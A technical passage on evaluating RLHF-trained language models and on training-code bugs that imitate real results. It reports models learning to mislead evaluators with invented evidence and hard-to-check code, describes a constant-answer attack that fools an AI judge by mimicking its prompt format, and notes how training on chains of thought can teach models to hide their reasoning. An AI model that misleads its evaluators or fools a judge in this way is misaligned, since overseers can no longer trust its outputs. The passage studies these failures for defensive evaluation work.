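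The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

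| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's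 program passed 58.3%, yet evaluators recognized only the earlier one as wrong. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct outputs, correctness rose and approval of wrong outputs increased much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of questions without enough information to answer them. The reward models never saw the passage, so a policy trained this way could raise its reward only by sounding right.

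Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with full passages for both models, a newer Llama and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, which is near chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer Llama and the step-by-step reasoning but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement required the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had with the original code, so that fall also depended on the model or the prompting. They did not rerun the human study or the task-specific reward. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of the programming result.

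*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the passage to imitate supervisors without time to check long documents. The criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the finding about evaluation less, because the human evaluators had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after training. Higher approval is therefore not evidence of higher correctness, even with careful raters.

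*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, but the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths.

### Circular win rates

Most teams use a language model as the judge instead of human raters. If the judge and the reward model were trained on preferences from the same source, the win rate partly measures the training objective. Suppose training leaves quality unchanged but adds a style that both the judge and the reward model overrate by 1 point. A judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula would give the new policy a 73% win rate against the SFT model.

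When Ivison and colleagues varied β, using GPT-4 both to supply the preferences and to judge the outputs, the win rate rose while mathematics accuracy fell. Human evaluation can be circular in the same way, for example if a team trains a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and then reports a Chatbot Arena ranking.

A second judge from another company helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on about 80%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict 82% of the time but matched human annotators only 64% and 65% of the time.

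These figures look like shared bias, but they could also arise if judges are less noisy than people. If people pick the better response 80% of the time and judges 95% of the time, with independent errors, two people agree on 68% of pairs, a person and a judge on 77%, and two judges on about 90%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, human annotators matched each other only 44% of the time. Many disagreements between people and judges involved a tie, and direct contradictions were rare for every pairing. Comparing judges with the majority vote of several annotators, or with known answers, would show whether the cause is shared bias or low noise.

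### Length control and the constant-answer attack

Judges often favour longer responses, as reward models do. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues added a correction for this bias to AlpacaEval. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the model being tested, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the prompt. They then used it to predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

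Suppose the log-odds of winning are 0.1 plus 0.3 for each extra 100 tokens. A policy that writes 100 tokens more than the SFT model wins 60% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 52.5%. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for shorter or longer answers, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

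Correcting for length leaves any bias towards headings, confidence or flattery in place. It can also remove real improvements if the extra text contains useful information. If the new policy's responses are always much longer, the regression has no comparisons at equal length and must extrapolate.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues attacked AlpacaEval 2 with a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread where the responses began and ended. With a GPT-4 model as the judge, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. An RLHF policy is unlikely to find such a text by chance, and newer judges may resist this one. But the attack shows that useless responses can get a high win rate, and anyone who read a few of them would notice the problem immediately.

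### How reliable are current judges?

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Running the same judge repeatedly reduces random variation but doesn't correct a systematic preference for whichever response comes first. Showing each pair in both orders addresses that preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict when the order was swapped in only 72% to 76% of comparisons of significance and clarity, though judges were generally more consistent on novelty and feasibility.

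Teams can also test a judge's verdict by rewording its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that agreement among human annotators fell by only about 0.07 kappa when they worked from paraphrased instructions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper proposes that judges should be at least as robust. If a new policy wins under one wording and loses under an equivalent one, the comparison is inconclusive.

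Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when almost every answer receives the same label. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled nearly all answers in one category "false", so they agreed on most of them. But their average kappa across categories was 0.118, because they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions. The same can happen when judges look for rare harmful responses.

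*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some of the clearest evidence of systematic error in a judge. Participants and the judge compared pairs of responses, only one of which used the participant's stored personal details. With ordinary instructions for using those details, participants preferred the personalised response in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. The judge picked the personalised response much more often. Where participants had a strong preference, the judge agreed with them only 59.6% of the time. A small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, so noise in the labels doesn't explain the judge's low score.

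*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) rules out label noise more directly by comparing two locally run judges with nine annotators whose ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967. With labels that consistent, any large gap between a judge and the annotators is probably the judge's error.

### Sampling error, checkpoints and seeds

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate is only an estimate, because it is measured on a limited number of prompts. The standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. A 55% win rate on 200 prompts therefore has an interval from about 48% to 62%, which includes 50%, or no improvement.

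| Prompts | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin at a 55% win rate (points) | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 |

A team needs about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. Counting ties as half a win narrows the confidence interval, but not always enough to separate a result from 50%. Chegini and colleagues' PPO policy had a win rate of 50.65% on 1,996 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the result is compatible with no change.

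Five labels for each of 200 prompts carry less information than 1,000 independent comparisons if labels on the same prompt are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 333 independent labels. Resampling whole prompts when computing the confidence interval accounts for this correlation.

Choosing a checkpoint by its win rate biases that win rate upward. Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints on 200 prompts each, and all are only as good as the SFT model. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring checkpoint will win about 55% of comparisons on average. Reusing the same prompts for every checkpoint usually reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so the team should test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts.

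All these intervals describe one trained policy. To claim that one recipe is better than another, a team must also account for variation between training runs, which more test prompts don't reduce. Suppose the true win rate varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per recipe, the difference between two recipes then has a standard error of 4.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. With five seeds each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, but the 95% margin is still about 4.4 points because the team must estimate the variation from so few runs.

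### Capability loss after RLHF

A policy can win more comparisons and still get worse at tasks that the comparisons rarely test. The best-known example is InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". In a less well-known example, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true.

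Ivison and colleagues' DPO experiments show how much the loss depends on the preference data. They started every run from the same SFT model.

| Preference data | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 44.2 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | 44.6 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
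| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

The Chatbot Arena run was a success if judged only on instruction following, but it lost 7 points in coding and 34 in safety. With StackExchange data, the average rose by a point, which hid a 5.5-point loss in coding. Teams should therefore compare the policy with its SFT model in each category, using the same prompts and template for both.

Capability tests can't replace preference comparisons. Labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study preferred InstructGPT to two models, each fine-tuned on a large collection of public language tasks, in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Those collections consist largely of questions with easily checked answers, while about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

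### Evaluations that don't share the reward's errors

The choice of evaluator should depend on where the reward came from. If GPT-4 supplied the preferences, human raters are more independent than another GPT model. If crowd workers supplied them, experts or programs that check answers are more independent than new crowd workers. Giving evaluators different instructions from those used to collect the training data also helps. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

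A team can use tasks with known answers to measure whether raters or judges have become easier to mislead. It collects 100 wrong answers from the SFT model and 100 from the final policy, mixes them with correct ones and counts how many wrong answers from each model the evaluator approves. With these sample sizes, a rise in the approval rate from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' task-specific setting, would be about 3.5 standard errors.

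For open-ended tasks, the team can instead test the judge by planting errors. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the participants' roles in summaries, so that one person did what another had done, and their larger reward model chose the original 97.2% of the time. A judge that fails such a test can't establish that a policy is accurate.

Expert reviewers should see the responses in random order, without model names, and have enough time to check facts or run code. Fifty responses from each model are too few for a precise win rate, but enough to reveal a common failure. The team should also include some pairs of similar length, so that reviewers aren't just rewarding detail. If the reviewers' preference disappears on those pairs, length probably explains much of the ordinary win rate.

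A team should validate its judge on responses from the finished policy, because optimisation can make a good measure useless. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, a word-overlap score, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models. On summaries from their RLHF models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

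## Which implementation errors and defaults look like training results?

A fair evaluation can show that a policy improved without showing why. The cause may be the reward, a bug, a library default or a lucky random seed. Errors in RLHF code rarely cause a crash. A broken run can look much like a working one because the policy starts out fluent, the optimiser raises whatever number it receives as the reward, and the training curves still change.

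### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues described an early example from their work on story continuations. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training moved the policy towards the outputs that labelers rated worst. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

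Reversing the whole training reward, r − β·KL, gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference and usually produces gibberish that anyone would notice. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This apparently cancelled the reversal for that term and left −r − β·KL, so the policy was still penalized for drifting away from natural text.

The optimum of that objective is π_ref·exp(−r/β)/Z. For the three summaries of the beach post at β = 1, this raises the probability of the worst summary from 70% to 87% and lowers that of the best from 1% to 0.06%. The KL is only 0.08 nats, so the run would look well restrained to anyone monitoring it.

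Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting labelers stop a training run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. A team can also catch a reversed reward before training by checking that the reward used in the update is higher for ten obviously good responses than for ten obviously bad ones.

### Where a response ends

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's Reddit summarisation project with Pythia models and documents more than 20 details of the code, several of which concern how it handles the end of a response.

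Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code fills the short ones with a padding token. Some models have no padding token, and developers commonly reuse the end-of-text token instead. Training code leaves padding out of the loss, so it then leaves out the end-of-text token too, and SFT never teaches the model to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing. A team that sees long responses after RLHF may blame the reward model for a fault in the SFT data.

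Using the end-of-text token as padding can also make the code read the wrong reward. A reward model produces a number at every token, but only the one at the end-of-text token is meaningful, because the model's training loss applies only there. Huang and colleagues' code finds that number by stepping back one place from the first padding token. In one of their examples, the summary ends with a question mark, where the number is 0.24, followed by the end-of-text token, where it is 0.65. If end-of-text and padding are the same token, the code steps back to the question mark and uses 0.24 as the reward instead of 0.65.

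A response cut off by the length limit has no end-of-text token, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1, as they suspect OpenAI did. This penalty can be too mild, as can the fixed penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs. For one post, Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave an SFT summary −3.4 and the human-written summary −1.7, so a cut-off response would have scored higher than both. A team can detect this problem by comparing the average reward of finished responses with the fixed penalty.

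Some discrepancies are harmless. Padding on the left instead of the right changed the same reward model's average score by about 0.0005 points.

### Dropout, whitening and optimiser defaults

PPO divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the batch was sampled. Before the first update, this ratio should be exactly 1. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same text different probabilities on each pass. The ratios then differ from 1 before the policy has learned anything, and the KL estimate becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in all three training stages.

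Sampling temperature can cause a similar error. Suppose the policy gives one of two tokens a probability of 80%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises this to 88%, so code that still uses 80% has the wrong probability for the policy that generated the text. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier reproduction of the code behind Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, reports an informal test of this error in which the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

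Whitening the rewards helped Mukobi and colleagues, but in Huang and colleagues' runs it lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter. At equal length, the policies did about equally well with and without whitening. A team that looked only at the overall win rate would conclude that whitening had reduced quality.

The formula offers a possible explanation for the shorter summaries, though neither reproduction tests it. The code whitens the per-token rewards, then adds the mean back. Suppose every response has 30 tokens, with a reward of 3 at the last token and 0 at the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so each zero becomes

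(0 − 0.1)/0.54 + 0.1 ≈ −0.09.

Each additional token now subtracts 0.09 points, which is an unintended length penalty. If the final reward were −3, each additional token would add 0.09 points instead.

The optimiser's implementation can also change the result. Hugging Face found that Adam, with the same settings, takes larger early steps in PyTorch than in TensorFlow, the library OpenAI had used. Adam divides each step by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant. PyTorch's formula makes this constant much smaller early in training, about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's at the first step with the usual decay rate of 0.999. The table compares the two implementations, and a PyTorch version that uses TensorFlow's formula, after two epochs on the same recorded data.

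| | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the previous policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

For the small GPT-2, the final results were similar with either formula. For the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's formula made the updates more aggressive, and in one seed the KL from the reference reached 17.5 nats, although the controller's target was 6. A team that tested only PyTorch's formula could wrongly conclude that larger models are generally unstable.

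### Seeds that fail

Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KLs of about 50 and 85 nats. Both had a higher reward than the other runs even after subtracting the KL penalties, which at β = 0.05 were 2.5 and 4.25 points. But GPT-3.5 preferred the two runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

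A team that ran only one of the four seeds would have had an even chance of seeing a failure, and if it had run all four and kept the policy with the highest reward, it would have chosen a failed one. The 1-billion-parameter reward models may have been easy to exploit, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. The seeds also applied to SFT and the reward model, so the results don't show which stage caused the runs to differ.

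Success on several seeds is limited evidence that a recipe is stable. If a recipe fails a third of the time, four runs will still all succeed about 20% of the time.

Hugging Face believes that OpenAI's 2019 code shuffled the prompts with the same seed in every parallel process. If eight processes each read the same list from the start, a batch of 512 responses covers only 64 distinct prompts. The log would still show a batch size of 512, and the gradient would be noisier than the team expected.

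### When sampling and training software disagree

Most large runs use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the numbers, and the two programs add in different orders. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, a rounding difference can change which parts are used.

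*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the sampling and training programs can give different predictions with the same weights. When Qwen3-8B had written "The problem states", the sampling program ranked "that" as the most likely next token, while the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line. In the paper's training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in log-probability between the two programs was small, but for some tokens it was close to 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

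Policy-gradient methods assume that the policy being updated also generated the responses. With this mismatch, a slightly different policy generated them, so training unintentionally becomes off-policy. To isolate the effect, the paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The paper compares two runs that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, one with VeXact and one with a standard sampler, vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first, then got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on the 2024 AIME from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

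In GRPO runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matched version's training reward stayed at about 0.93. In the usual version, where the training program recomputes the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps and later collapsed to nearly zero. The usual version's KL from the policy that generated each batch stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps. When the sampler's own probabilities were used for the old policy, the reward still fell to about 0.4.

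In a separate test, the mismatch misdirected updates. During the first ten training steps on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

In an RLHF run, a team could mistake the same decline for overoptimisation and raise β in response. These experiments used checkable answers and ran for hundreds of steps or more, so they don't show how much damage the mismatch does in a short run with a learned reward. Logging the average and largest differences between the two programs' log-probabilities, on the same tokens and weights, would at least show whether the mismatch exists.

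Some fixes reduce the mismatch at its source. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists training in FP16, a number format that rounds less coarsely than the usual BF16, and using kernels (low-level numerical routines) whose results do not depend on batch size. It also recommends passing the sampled token IDs directly to the training program, because converting them to text and back can produce different tokens.

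Other fixes correct the gradient instead. Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by k = p/q, where p is the training program's probability and q the sampler's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that

k = p + (1 − p)·e^δ,

where δ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for that token. If δ = 1, k is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 but 2.55 for one with p = 0.1. Exact correction is unbiased, but a few enormous values of k can dominate the gradient. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps k, for example at 2, and IcePop ignores tokens whose k falls outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues' own method, CIS, uses a lower cap for tokens with a higher p.

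They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three seeds for each method. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact correction | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
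| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

For the first model, IcePop raised reinforcement learning's gain from 2.1 to 5.3 points. If a team compares a new algorithm that has a correction with an old one that doesn't, the correction alone could account for the improvement. The ranking of the corrections is less certain, because CIS is the researchers' own method and its lead over IcePop on DeepSeek-V2-Lite is smaller than the variation between seeds.

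A badly set correction can do more harm than the mismatch it is meant to correct. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced the first model's average to 8.9. CIS also needs a lower limit on 1 − p, because otherwise its cap acts on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Without that limit, the average fell from 34.8 to 29.0, erasing almost all the gain from training.

### Longer wrong answers under GRPO

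Growing responses are easy to mistake for better reasoning, especially since R1-Zero's responses grew as its accuracy rose. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues identify another possible cause in GRPO's objective. Without clipping and the KL penalty, it is

J = (1/G)·Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|)·Σₜ ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ,

where G is the number of responses in the group, |yᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens, ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for token t, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage.

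The factor 1/|yᵢ| divides the advantage evenly among the response's tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the factor favours short ones. With a learned reward, responses that score below the group's average are affected in the same way as wrong answers, and those that score above it in the same way as correct ones.

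Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response and no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In their runs, wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. They also found the length factor in several open PPO implementations. The objective that Yu and colleagues adopted in 2026 still includes it.

Logging the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately helps reveal the problem. If only the wrong answers grow, the length factor is a likely cause, and a run with a constant divisor can confirm it. Harder problems also tend to produce more wrong answers, and longer ones, so a team should compare lengths on the same problems over time.

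### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. The spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

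Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gain to clipping. PPO and GRPO usually stop raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling, and stop lowering it below 0.8 times. Above the upper limit, only negative advantages have an effect, and they push the probability down. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages have an effect, and they push it up. A token sampled at 90% probability can never reach 1.2 times that value, so clipping can only push it back up. A token sampled at 10% can cross either limit. Averaged over many random rewards, training therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does most often.

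Before RL training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were more often correct. The share of answers with code rose above 90% during training, even with uninformative rewards. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model's accuracy.

Later work disputes how much of this was reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the model completed more than half of the questions exactly. This suggests the benchmark was in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Part of such a gain can also come from recovering accuracy lost to an unsuitable prompt template.

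These explanations give different causes, but under any of them a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. A control run with random rewards directly measures how much correct rewards add. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random ones did.

For RLHF, the team can run a control that shuffles the reward model's scores among responses to the same prompt. This keeps the scale and spread of the rewards but removes their connection to quality. Everything else, including the number of steps, should stay the same, and the control needs several seeds too. If the normal policy wins 57% of comparisons with the SFT model and the shuffled-reward policy wins 54%, only about 3 points come from what the reward model learned.

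### Graders that receive the wrong text

The reward can also be wrong because the grader's input includes text that should have been left out. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers may hide this reasoning from the grader, because rewarding reasoning that looks good can teach a model to conceal what it would otherwise have written, making the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

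*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several implementation errors. In its risk report on Claude Mythos, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research argues that an earlier, smaller error of the same kind should have led Anthropic to change its development process.

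A grader can also receive too little text, as with the shortened passages that Chandna and colleagues found in the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In both cases the grader still returns a plausible score and the reward can still rise, so the team has to inspect the exact text that reaches the grader. It can put one unique marker in the reasoning and another in the last line of the prompt, then check, for every type of task in the training mix, that the grader's input never contains the first marker and always contains the second.
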